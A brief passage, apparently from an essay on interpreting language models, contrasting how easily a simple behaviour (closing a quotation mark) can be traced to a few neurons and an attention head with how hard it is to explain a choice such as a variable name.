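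A programmer can examine two neurons and an attention head to see why such a model closed a piece of text with a double quotation mark. To explain why it produced a particular variable name, someone first has to turn that question into a task and search the network for another circuit, which may be too large to read.
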